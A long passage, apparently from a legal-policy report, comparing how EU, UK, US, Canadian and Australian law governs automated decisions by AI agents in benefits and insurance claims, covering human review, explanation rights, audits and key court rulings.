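When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

An automated decision may use health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. In Germany, Section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act lets an insurer automate a claims decision that gives the customer what they asked for. It allows automated refusals only when the insurer applies binding fee rules for medical treatment, and the customer can then demand a human review. The insurer may use health data in both situations. For most claims, these rules amount to the "approving only" degree of delegation.

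### When is one agent's score itself the decision?

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice considered what counts as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

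The Court ruled that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the woman would have had no way to get an explanation. The lender couldn't explain the score because it hadn't calculated it, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the lender's decision.

Under the ruling, an outside company that runs a fraud agent for an insurer may be making the decision in law if the insurer's handlers draw strongly on the agent's score, even though the company never writes to the claimant. The Court set no percentage for "strongly". If handlers refuse 95% of claims that score above 80 out of 100, they may be following the score, or the score may be accurate. To find out, the insurer could copy 50 test files and change only the score, from 20 to 90. If handlers approve 48 of the originals but only 10 of the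 altered copies, the score largely determines the result.

When one insurer runs all the agents, it answers for every step, so there is no gap in responsibility between two organisations. *SCHUFA* could still matter, because the Court looked at what determined the outcome and not only at the last formal act. A patient could therefore argue that a coverage agent's finding was the decision and the handler's signature a formality. That is a reasonable extension of the ruling, but the case concerned a credit score and two separate organisations.

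### What explanation does the person get?

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because a credit company's automated system had rated her credit too weak. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit company had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so handing over a complex formula isn't enough.

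The Court suggested that an organisation could explain how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. This is the same idea as a counterfactual pair. The city could tell the tenant with the misread payslip that it would have approved her if her income had been 1,000 dollars a month instead of 2,150. Ordinary code can work that out exactly, but a language-model agent's answer might vary between runs.

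An organisation that forwards a coverage agent's written reasons hasn't necessarily explained what the agent actually did. The decision record is a better basis for the explanation.

A company can't refuse to explain just because it calls its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority confirmed that it had fined Uber for automating decisions about its drivers. The fine was 824,990,000 euros, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator, CNIL. In 2020 CNIL had received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, but the Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. Uber's systems were not language-model agents, but the legal question would be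 the same if they had been.

The events took place from 2018 to 2022. Toby Sterling of Reuters reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber temporarily suspended some drivers when its systems suspected fraud, such as unnecessary detours to raise the fare. The Dutch regulator also found that computers had suspended drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently. It reasoned that no person had taken part in these decisions and that they significantly affected drivers, who could not earn money from Uber while suspended.

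Uber disputes part of this account and says it will appeal. It says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that its policies include human reviews and ways to dispute a suspension. It also calls the fine disproportionate, saying it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025.

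The temporary suspensions matter most for benefits and claims. An automatic stop on payments can leave a person without money for rent, even if the agency treats it as a precaution while staff investigate possible fraud. Letting the person object afterwards doesn't make the original stop a human decision. The chance to object is a safeguard under Article 22 for automated decisions that already fall within an exception. The fine reflects one regulator's reading of the law, and the appeal may change the result.

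### Which uses are high-risk under the AI Act?

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. They include use by public authorities, or others acting for them, to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits and services. The city's housing benefit system would be high-risk if the city were in the EU.

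The insurance entry is much narrower, covering only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Home contents, motor, travel and pet insurance fall outside it, so a system like Nemo would not be high-risk. The entry also doesn't mention claims. "Risk assessment" more naturally means the assessment an insurer makes before it offers cover, though a patient's lawyer could argue that it includes deciding whether an illness began before the policy. A public health insurer is different because the entry on public benefits includes healthcare services.

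A system on the list can be exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for an assessment. A system that profiles people, which means evaluating personal matters such as their health or finances by automated means, cannot be exempt. A program that only sorts documents by type might qualify for the exemption, but an agent that estimates a tenant's income probably would not.

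### Who owes which duty?

The Act calls the developer a "provider". An organisation can be both provider and deployer. If the city builds its own agents on a general-purpose model, it takes on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

| Duty | Who owes it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Provider | Find foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, reduce them, and test against measures set in advance |
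| Data | Provider, and deployer for data it controls | The provider checks training and test data for gaps and bias. The deployer makes sure that input data suit the purpose |
| Logs | Both | The provider builds in automatic logging. Each keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Both | The provider makes it possible to understand, override and stop the system. The deployer assigns trained people with authority |
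| Accuracy | Provider | Reach an appropriate level and state it in the instructions for use |
| Use and monitoring | Deployer | Follow the instructions, report serious problems, and tell people that it uses the system on them |
| Fundamental-rights assessment | Some deployers | Before first use, describe who may suffer harm, how people oversee the system and how anyone can complain |
| Explanation | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision to a person it harms |

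The fundamental-rights assessment applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of the listed systems for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. The city would have to carry one out. So would a private insurer that uses AI to price health cover, but probably not an insurer that uses AI only on health claims.

Unlike Article 22, the explanation duty also applies when a person made the decision based on the system's output. A tenant could therefore ask what the agents contributed even if a caseworker carefully reviewed her file. The duty does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

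If the city kept logs for only the Act's six-month minimum, an auditor who arrived at the end of the year would find about half of that year's logs gone. The logs the Act requires may also contain less than a full decision record, so other laws and the city's own policy have to cover what is missing.

The Act sets no maximum error rate. The provider must declare an accuracy level, but the city would still need to ask for the rates of wrongful denials and wrongful approvals separately. For benefits and insurance systems, the provider also assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. Under the human oversight duty, reviewers must stay aware of automation bias, though awareness may not do much to prevent it.

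One provision helps with testing for discrimination by allowing a provider, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. This doesn't help if nobody has collected the data.

### Dates, guidelines and standards

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but for systems listed in Annex III they now start on 2 December 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package, and the Council of the EU adopted the part on AI on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The right to an explanation depends on a system being high-risk, so in practice it should also start in December 2027.

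A system already in use before that date mostly stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly. An insurer that prices health cover with agents could therefore gain by launching before then, although replacing the model behind one agent might well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributes the delay to late standards, guidance and national authorities. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Those guidelines matter for health insurers because they could clarify whether "risk assessment" includes claims.

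The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original April 2025 deadline for the technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal duties that the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create that presumption. Until a standard is listed, a vendor's claim to follow it is only a promise of good practice.

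### Will Article 22 change?

The other part of the omnibus would amend the GDPR. The Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 so that an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This would remove the main obstacle for insurers. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects to the Commission's move away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, makes a similar criticism.

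Governments also seem to have had doubts. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early Council compromise appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Summaries of that position in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* cover personal data, AI training and cookies but don't mention Article 22. The omission would be consistent with a decision to leave the article unchanged, but doesn't confirm it. The answer should be in the Council's mandate, document ST 14756/26.

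The Council's position is not law. The European Parliament still has to agree its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, and EU leaders aim to finish by the end of 2027. A deployer designing a system now should follow the current Article 22.

### The United Kingdom's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so its main rules on automated decisions are in data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have been in force since 5 February 2026.

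Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no person had "meaningful human involvement" in it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, the organisation must consider how far the decision was based on profiling.

Article 22B still restricts solely automated significant decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. Such a decision is allowed if the person explicitly consents. Otherwise, it must be necessary for a contract or have legal authority, and it must also serve a substantial public interest. Insurance, including claims handling, can meet the public-interest requirement if it satisfies further conditions.

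For all such decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of human involvement are meaningful and which effects are significant.

The UK used to ban these automated decisions with some exceptions, but for ordinary data it now allows them with safeguards. A UK motor insurer could refuse a claim automatically without consent if it had a lawful basis for using the data and offered the safeguards. An EU insurer would need one of the three exceptions. EU and UK rules remain much closer for health claims.

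### The UK regulator's test

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), its draft guidance on the new articles, on 31 March 2026. According to Mondaq, the guidance's test for meaningful involvement is active review before a decision takes effect, not a token sign-off. Under this test, a later appeal to a person does not make the first decision human.

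The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO expected to publish the final guidance that summer. No final version appears in accounts of the ICO's work up to November, so deployers should treat the wording as a draft unless the ICO's website shows otherwise. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions should follow in 2027. Courts must take the code into account, which gives it more force than ordinary guidance. Fines for breaking the underlying law can already reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

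Organisations may not recognise their own systems as automated. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that in 2024 only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making. It also suggests that many others call their systems "decision support" because a person takes some part. In another survey it cites, 84% of organisations that use AI said they check its outputs, but only 67% reported significant checking. The ICO's research on recruitment found employers who were probably making solely automated decisions without knowing or admitting it. Insurers and agencies could easily make the same mistake.

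On 8 October 2026 the ICO asked for evidence on AI agents and set out its current expectations. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) explains that organisations should assess the whole workflow, because several small machine decisions can add up to a significant one. Approving one step doesn't necessarily give a person meaningful involvement in the result. The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, weigh the factors it relied on, and have the authority to change the outcome.

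The ICO also suggests that deployers register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions, and keep logs that let them reconstruct what happened. The call closed on 20 November. The ICO's expectations are useful guidance for anyone designing such a system now, but it may still change them after considering the responses.

### One denied health-insurance claim

Suppose a patient submits the medical claim from *InsClaimBench* to a private health insurer in the EU or the UK, and the extraction agent's summary again omits the accident that makes the claim payable. The coverage agent proposes a refusal. A claims handler reads the summary for two minutes and signs the refusal.

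| Question | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Did software decide alone? | Probably, if the handler did not consider the relevant data | Probably, if the handler's involvement was not meaningful |
| If so, was that lawful? | Only under one of the three exceptions, plus explicit consent or a public-interest law for the health data | Only with explicit consent, or with a contract or legal authority plus a substantial public interest |
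| What can she demand? | A human review, a chance to give her side and contest the refusal, and an explanation on request | The same, and the insurer must provide information about the decision |
| Do AI Act duties apply? | Probably not, even after December 2027 | The UK has no equivalent |

The insurer will answer that the handler made the decision. The patient's best reply is that nobody could have weighed the accident from a summary that omitted it. The decision record could settle this if it shows which pages the handler opened. Without such a record, the insurer would struggle to prove that the review was meaningful.

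Suppose the handler did open the hospital's letter, read it properly and still missed the accident. The refusal is just as wrong, but a person made it, so the claimant loses the special rights over automated decisions in both the EU and the UK. She can still ask for a copy of her data and have the missing accident added to her record. To get the money, she has to rely on the insurance contract, a complaint or a court.

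### What the law leaves open about chains of agents

Neither EU nor UK law specifies which step in a chain of agents counts as the decision. Suppose a planner agent sends the patient's claim to a slow queue, and she waits two months for an answer. The agent hasn't refused the claim, but she may have gone without treatment while she waited. She could use *SCHUFA* or the ICO's whole-workflow approach to argue that the routing was a significant decision, but neither provides a clear rule.

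It is also unclear how much of the chain a reviewer has to understand. A handler who reads the original letter can check the extracted facts without knowing how the seven agents exchanged messages. But the handler can't tell from the letter whether the fraud agent's score led the coverage agent to interpret the policy strictly. The ICO expects reviewers to weigh the factors the system relied on, which could mean only the factors in the final draft or those used by every agent.

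Responsibility is hard to divide when several companies supply the agents. Data protection law puts most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. An insurer can't pass that role to a vendor by buying its software. But the ICO wants "controller" to be read broadly, so a vendor that sets an agent's permissions may become one too. The patient could then have rights against both companies, and each might say that the other has the explanation.

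The AI Act has a similar problem because it regulates an "AI system" according to its intended purpose. Seven agents that together assess eligibility for a benefit look like one high-risk system, but a vendor that sells only a document-sorting agent could claim that its product is exempt because it merely prepares material. If that agent misfiles an accident report, the city would owe the Act's duties for the whole system, while the vendor might owe hardly any of them.

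## What do laws in the United States and elsewhere require?

The United States has no equivalent of the GDPR or the AI Act. A claimant's rights there depend on who made the decision, what it was about and where she lives. A family that loses its food benefits has constitutional rights that an insurer's customer lacks. Two neighbours whose health plans refuse the same claim may have different rights if their employers fund the plans differently.

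### Duties that predate AI

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that New York had to offer people a hearing before it stopped their welfare payments. The recipient must get notice of the reasons and a chance to present evidence and question witnesses. An impartial official must base the decision on that evidence and explain it. These duties come from the constitutional guarantee of due process, so they apply whether a clerk or a multi-agent system prepared the case.

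The Court required less for disability benefits in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Courts now weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. This test is close to the formula for when a review is worth doing. An agency that can't state its system's rate of wrongful denials will struggle to argue that the risk is low. In 2016 a federal court found that an Idaho formula for setting disabled adults' care budgets was so unreliable that it violated due process.

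Constitutional due process binds public agencies but not private insurers. The Supreme Court hasn't settled whether it protects first-time applicants as fully as people who already receive a benefit. For SNAP, the food benefit, federal law gives refused applicants a hearing too. It also requires states to use civil servants hired on merit to certify households, which makes it hard to let AI agents decide eligibility alone.

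SNAP has something close to an outside audit. States recheck a random sample of cases every month, and federal staff check some of them again. But the main result, the payment error rate, covers only households that receive benefits, and wrongful denials go into a separate measure. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will pay part of the cost of benefits, though some of the states with the highest rates will start later. A state could therefore save money by reducing wrongful approvals even if its agents refused more eligible people.

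Private companies also have legal duties. A lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit, and "you did not reach the required score" isn't specific enough. Most states forbid insurers from denying claims without a reasonable investigation and require them to explain a denial promptly and accurately. An insurer whose AI agents lost the accident report from a medical claim might have broken both rules. In many states, only the regulator can enforce these rules directly.

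Civil rights laws also apply to decisions that AI agents help to make. An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases in which a neutral-looking rule unintentionally disadvantages a group, which has made these cases harder to pursue federally. State discrimination laws may still cover them.

### When does software influence a decision in Colorado?

Colorado's law on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189*, was signed on 14 May 2026 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It covers software whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending.

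Having a person sign the decision does not exempt a system from Colorado's AI act, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). This is a major difference from data protection law in the EU and the UK, where the special rights over automated decisions do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved.

The act excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, draft, translate or route material for human review. Utah's assistant for unemployment staff resembles such a tool, but an agent that recommends a refusal does not. The exclusion is awkward because a summary that omits one fact can determine the result, as the medical claim showed. The act's definition of a consequential decision also excludes fraud-prevention activities, so a company might argue that the act doesn't cover a fraud agent's work.

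The Colorado attorney general's October draft rules, described in Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), presume that software influenced a decision if the person deciding reviewed its score or recommendation and reached a matching result. The deployer can rebut this by showing, for instance, that the person independently analysed substantial original evidence. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) reports that, under the rules adopted in November, software can also count as an influence if it filters the information people consider or makes the decision without meaningful human involvement.

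Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that people at the October hearing on the rules disagreed about cases in which a careful reviewer would have reached the same answer anyway. Some wanted the test to depend on whether the reviewer relied on the software, while others supported the presumption.

A deployer could test whether the software's recommendations affect decisions by hiding them from reviewers in a random half of 1,000 files. If reviewers refused 20% of applicants when they saw the recommendation and 11% when they didn't, the software would clearly be affecting decisions. Equal rates would be weaker evidence that it had no effect, because it could lead reviewers to approve some applicants they would otherwise have refused and to refuse as many they would otherwise have approved.

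### What a refused person can demand

Before such a system influences a decision, a Colorado deployer must tell people that it uses one. A prominent public notice is enough. After a refusal or another adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, explain the person's rights and say how to get more information.

The act doesn't expressly require a deployer to give reasons for a refusal. A notice saying "We refused your loan after software scored your application" would describe the decision and the software's role but wouldn't help the applicant much. Accounts of the October draft rules differ on whether a notice must include reasons. Mondaq reports that the draft removed a separate duty to give the "principal reasons" but kept the phrase in several examples. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) lists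 principal reasons among the things a notice must contain. A deployer should give them even if the rules don't require it, because a person can't correct a fact if she doesn't know the decision depended on it.

The person can have factual errors corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Suppose a lender's agent mistakes an applicant's two-week paycheck for a month's pay, which roughly halves her calculated income, and gives her a high risk score. She can have the pay period corrected, and her score may change when the lender reruns the application, but she can't demand a particular score.

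She can also ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. These conditions are similar to those for workable review. A doctor who saw only billing codes would probably not meet them if the patient's file was available.

The October draft allows 45 days to complete a review. An applicant who gets her notice on day 30 and asks for review at once could wait until day 75. If she first asks for more information about the system, and the answer takes the full 15 days allowed, she could wait until day 90. The draft would require the deployer to pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while it corrects her data. It also presumes that review is commercially reasonable when a refusal causes a severe and irreversible loss of a basic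 need, such as food or shelter. The adopted rules specify when companies can decline review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*.

For at least three years, developers and deployers must keep records "reasonably necessary" to show compliance with the act. The act mentions version numbers and change logs but doesn't specifically mention extracted facts or messages between agents, so a deployer might comply and still be unable to reconstruct a disputed case. Developers must also tell deployers about material updates within a reasonable time, which would help deployers decide when to retest.

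### Most insurers and agencies fall outside

The act covers insurance claims, health care and public benefits, among other areas, but it exempts most of the organisations that decide such cases.

Insurers subject to an earlier Colorado law on algorithms and outside data count as compliant with the new act in their insurance work. The earlier law bars unfair discrimination, including in claims management, but it doesn't give a refused customer the new act's right to human review. Organisations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, including health insurers, are also largely exempt from the new act, but they must still give patients a general notice that they use such technology.

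The act probably doesn't cover public agencies either. Mondaq reports that the attorney general's department said in its October cover letter that the act does not apply to state and local governments, although it encouraged them to comply voluntarily. If the fictional city with the housing benefit were in Colorado, the tenant with the misread payslip would have to rely on due process and the benefit's own rules. The act matters more to lenders, landlords and employers than to most organisations that decide benefits or insurance claims.

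### What Colorado dropped from its 2024 act

Colorado passed a broader AI act in 2024, then repealed and replaced it before it took effect. The new act drops the risk-management programme, the annual impact assessment and the duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*). The 2024 act would also have required a statement of the principal reasons for an adverse decision. It already provided for human review on appeal where technically feasible, although Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe human review as a new right.

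Critics called the 2024 act unworkable and said it would stifle innovation and burden small companies most. An impact assessment can also become paperwork that nobody uses. The Trump administration objected in particular to the discrimination duties, arguing that they pushed developers towards race- and sex-conscious decisions.

The argument for the duties Colorado dropped is that individual rights only help people who use them, and few people appeal a refusal. A patient also can't tell from their own notice that a system treats one clinic's claims worse than another's. Colorado could have met part of the objection about cost by keeping only a short testing duty for high-stakes decisions.

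Business groups still consider the replacement too demanding. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asks for at least 12 months to comply after the rules are final and for a published estimate of their cost. The attorney general's department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw says is too indefinite for companies to plan around. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

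### The rules and the lawsuit in December 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 act, and the federal government moved to join the case. The court paused enforcement on 27 April at the request of xAI and the attorney general. The law that replaced the act removed the discrimination duties that the suit mainly challenged, which makes many of xAI's claims moot, according to National Law Review.

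The suit could still delay the new act. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), dated 27 November, reports that the state adopted its rules late the previous week. xAI then had 28 days, until about 18 December, to file a motion asking the court to block the act. If xAI files the motion, which is not guaranteed, the attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on it.

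The rules also needed a formal opinion from the attorney general. They become final 20 days after publication, so they would have to be published by 12 December to be final on 1 January. A deployer should prepare for the January date, but may not face enforcement then.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement if a fix is possible, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The act gives a person who is refused no new right to sue. In discrimination cases under existing law, it divides fault between the developer and the deployer, and a contract generally can't make one of them cover the other's share.

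### California's narrower privacy rules

California's new rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027, but they cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A decision falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision (Taft, *Reminder*, 2026). If a loan officer reads the whole file and then follows the software's recommendation, the decision may be covered in Colorado but not in California.

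Where the rules apply, the business must give notice in advance and let the person opt out or appeal to someone who can overturn the result. If asked, it must also explain how the system processed their information and how the business used the output. The privacy rules also require a risk assessment.

California's rules do little for people with insurance claims or benefit cases. Their list of covered areas leaves out insurance and public benefits, which Colorado's includes (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They also apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million. California's list does include health care services, so a patient might argue that refusing to pay for care amounts to refusing the care, but she would often still lose because of exemptions for medical data.

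### Which health denials need a clinician?

Since January 2025, California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has prohibited health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, though software may still approve care. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make those decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and, where relevant, the patient's medical history and circumstances. The rule covers reviews before, during and after treatment.

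SB 1120 also requires insurers to review the tool's performance periodically and let the state inspect the tool. The tool may not base its decision solely on data about groups of patients.

Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial of a claim or of a request for advance approval on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgment and can't rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include a single model, a team of agents or a junior colleague.

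Both laws leave out refusals on grounds other than medical necessity, such as a lapsed policy, an excluded service or a missing form. In the medical claim from *InsClaimBench*, the agents would refuse payment because they concluded the treatment fell in a waiting period. Nobody would have judged whether it was medically necessary, so neither law would clearly require a clinician to review the refusal. Many of the errors described so far, such as misread dates and dropped exceptions, lead to such refusals.

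Insurers might therefore gain from describing a medical dispute as a coverage question. A state could prevent this by requiring human review of every refusal, as the failed Florida bill would have done. Many simple refusals don't need a doctor, since a trained claims handler can check something like a policy date.

### Why state laws miss many employer plans

Large US employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. About two-thirds of workers with employer health coverage are in these self-funded plans. The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act, or ERISA, lets states regulate insurers but prevents them from treating self-funded plans as insurers.

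Suppose an insurer refuses two patients in Phoenix the same treatment, and the same software and doctor handle both refusals. Arizona's law applies to the patient whose employer bought her policy from the insurer. It generally doesn't apply to the other patient, whose employer funds its own plan.

The second patient still has federal rights. The plan must give specific reasons for the refusal and cite the plan terms it relied on. If she appeals, someone else must decide without deferring to the first decision, and must consult a suitable health professional if the refusal involved medical judgment. So a clinician might not be involved until she appeals. After the appeal, she can usually take a medical dispute to an outside reviewer.

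Most state law also does not apply to Medicare Advantage plans. Federal rules require these plans to have a physician or another suitable professional review a refusal based on medical necessity before they issue it.

### The insurance regulators' model bulletin

The NAIC, which coordinates state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have since issued a version of it. In the bulletin, regulators remind insurers that existing laws on claims handling and discrimination apply to decisions made with AI. They expect each insurer to have a written programme for governing, testing and monitoring its AI systems, including those it buys from vendors.

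Unlike SB 1120, the bulletin covers all types of insurance, so it would apply to a system like Nemo in a state that had adopted it. It gives the customer no new right to an explanation or a review, and sets no limit on errors. It is useful in practice because an examiner can ask for the test results, and the regulators' evaluation tool includes questions for requesting them.

### Could federal law override the states?

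In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump criticised Colorado's 2024 act in Executive Order 14365 and told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law. On 1 December 2026, Barnes & Thornburg said the US still had no uniform federal framework for AI in the workplace.

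A federal ban on state AI laws would probably threaten California's SB 1120 more than it would threaten older legal duties. Congress can't abolish due process by statute, and a general rule against refusing claims without investigation isn't an AI law. States that want lasting protection may do better to regulate how claims are refused, as Arizona did, than to regulate the software.

### Rules for US federal agencies

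The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the main rules for federal agencies in its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. They cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects a person's rights or access to services. A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees it.

An agency must test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who didn't work on the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, make sure people can intervene, and offer those affected a timely human review and appeal where appropriate.

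National security systems are exempt, and so are limited pilots that meet certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary of them.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices, and must stop using high-impact systems that don't comply. Under a previous version of the rules, agencies had extensions for about 200 uses at the end of 2024, which is a reason for caution about whether they all met this deadline. Agencies also don't have to report error rates in their public inventories.

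The memorandum could cover the tools the companies use in WISeR, the Medicare test, if the tools' output is a principal basis for decisions on requests. It doesn't bind state agencies, so Nevada can use its unemployment tool without following it.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires stronger safeguards for systems that could do more harm. It applies to most federal departments but not to provinces or private insurers. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels.

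| Level | Expected effect | Can software make the final decision? | Expert review before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little, reversible and brief | Yes | Not required |
| II | Moderate and probably reversible | Yes | Required |
| III | High and hard to reverse | No | Required |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | No | Required, by more experts |

The department must test for bias before launch, monitor the results and tell people how to challenge a decision. At Level II and above, it must also give a meaningful explanation with any refusal.

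A department gets a 15% deduction from its impact score if it has at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk. Level III begins just above 50% of the maximum, so the deduction would move a system that scored 55% down to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Good safeguards may justify the lower level, but the department fills in the questionnaire itself and has a reason to score its safeguards generously.

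For benefits, Canada's approach still has an advantage over Colorado's because the testing happens before anyone loses money. It also avoids using reviewers' time on decisions with little effect. But the directive sets no minimum share of errors that officials must catch at Levels III and IV.

### Australia after Robodebt

The Robodebt royal commission recommended in 2023 that Australia create a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The framework would give people a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation of the process, and would let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. These proposals address Robodebt's main fault well, because an outside expert could have asked whether the law allowed income averaging.

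The Australian government consulted on a framework for automated decisions from November 2024 to January 2025, but it does not appear to have become law. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change will require agencies and companies covered by the Privacy Act to state in their privacy policies which significant decisions they automate, wholly or in large part, and what kinds of personal information they use to do so.

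A general statement in a privacy policy wouldn't tell a benefit recipient that the agency had averaged her income, and the change gives her no new right to human review. She can still ask for reasons and appeal under existing administrative law. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the previous tribunal in October 2024, and a revived Administrative Review Council can look for problems across many decisions. Looking across decisions could help, because the government continued Robodebt even after tribunal members had ruled against income averaging in individual cases. A federal policy updated in December 2025 also requires agencies to assess the impact of certain AI uses.

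### Duties compared

None of these laws clearly requires a deployer to have outsiders redecide a random sample of refused insurance claims. For benefits, SNAP's case checks come closest to such a requirement. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit, but only for bias in hiring tools.

| Jurisdiction or law | Testing before use | Human review | Reasons | Records | Outside audit |
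|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, public benefits | Required from December 2027 | Trained oversight from December 2027. Review on request if software decided alone | Explanation on request | Logs for at least six months from December 2027 | Not routine |
| UK | Impact assessment for high-risk data use | On request, if software decided alone | Information about the decision | No single fixed period | ICO can audit |
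| US, SNAP | No general AI test | State staff certify households. Hearing on request | Required | Three years | Federal checks on a sample |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Dropped | After an adverse outcome, if commercially reasonable | Decision and system's role | Three years | None |
| California's privacy rules | Risk assessment | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | Explanation on request | Risk assessments for at least five years | None of decisions |
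| California's SB 1120 | Periodic review, not a launch test | Clinician decides every medical-necessity denial, delay or change | Required by related state law | Tool open to inspection | Regulator can inspect |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | None | Medical director reviews every medical-necessity denial | Other laws apply | Other laws apply | None |
| NAIC model bulletin | Expected | Insurer sets oversight according to risk | Existing claims laws apply | Expected | Regulator can examine |
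| US federal agencies | Required for high-impact AI | Oversight, plus review on appeal where appropriate | Other laws apply | Proof of compliance | Review inside the agency |
| Canada, federal | Required | Person decides at Levels III and IV | With refusals from Level II | Required | Expert review from Level II |
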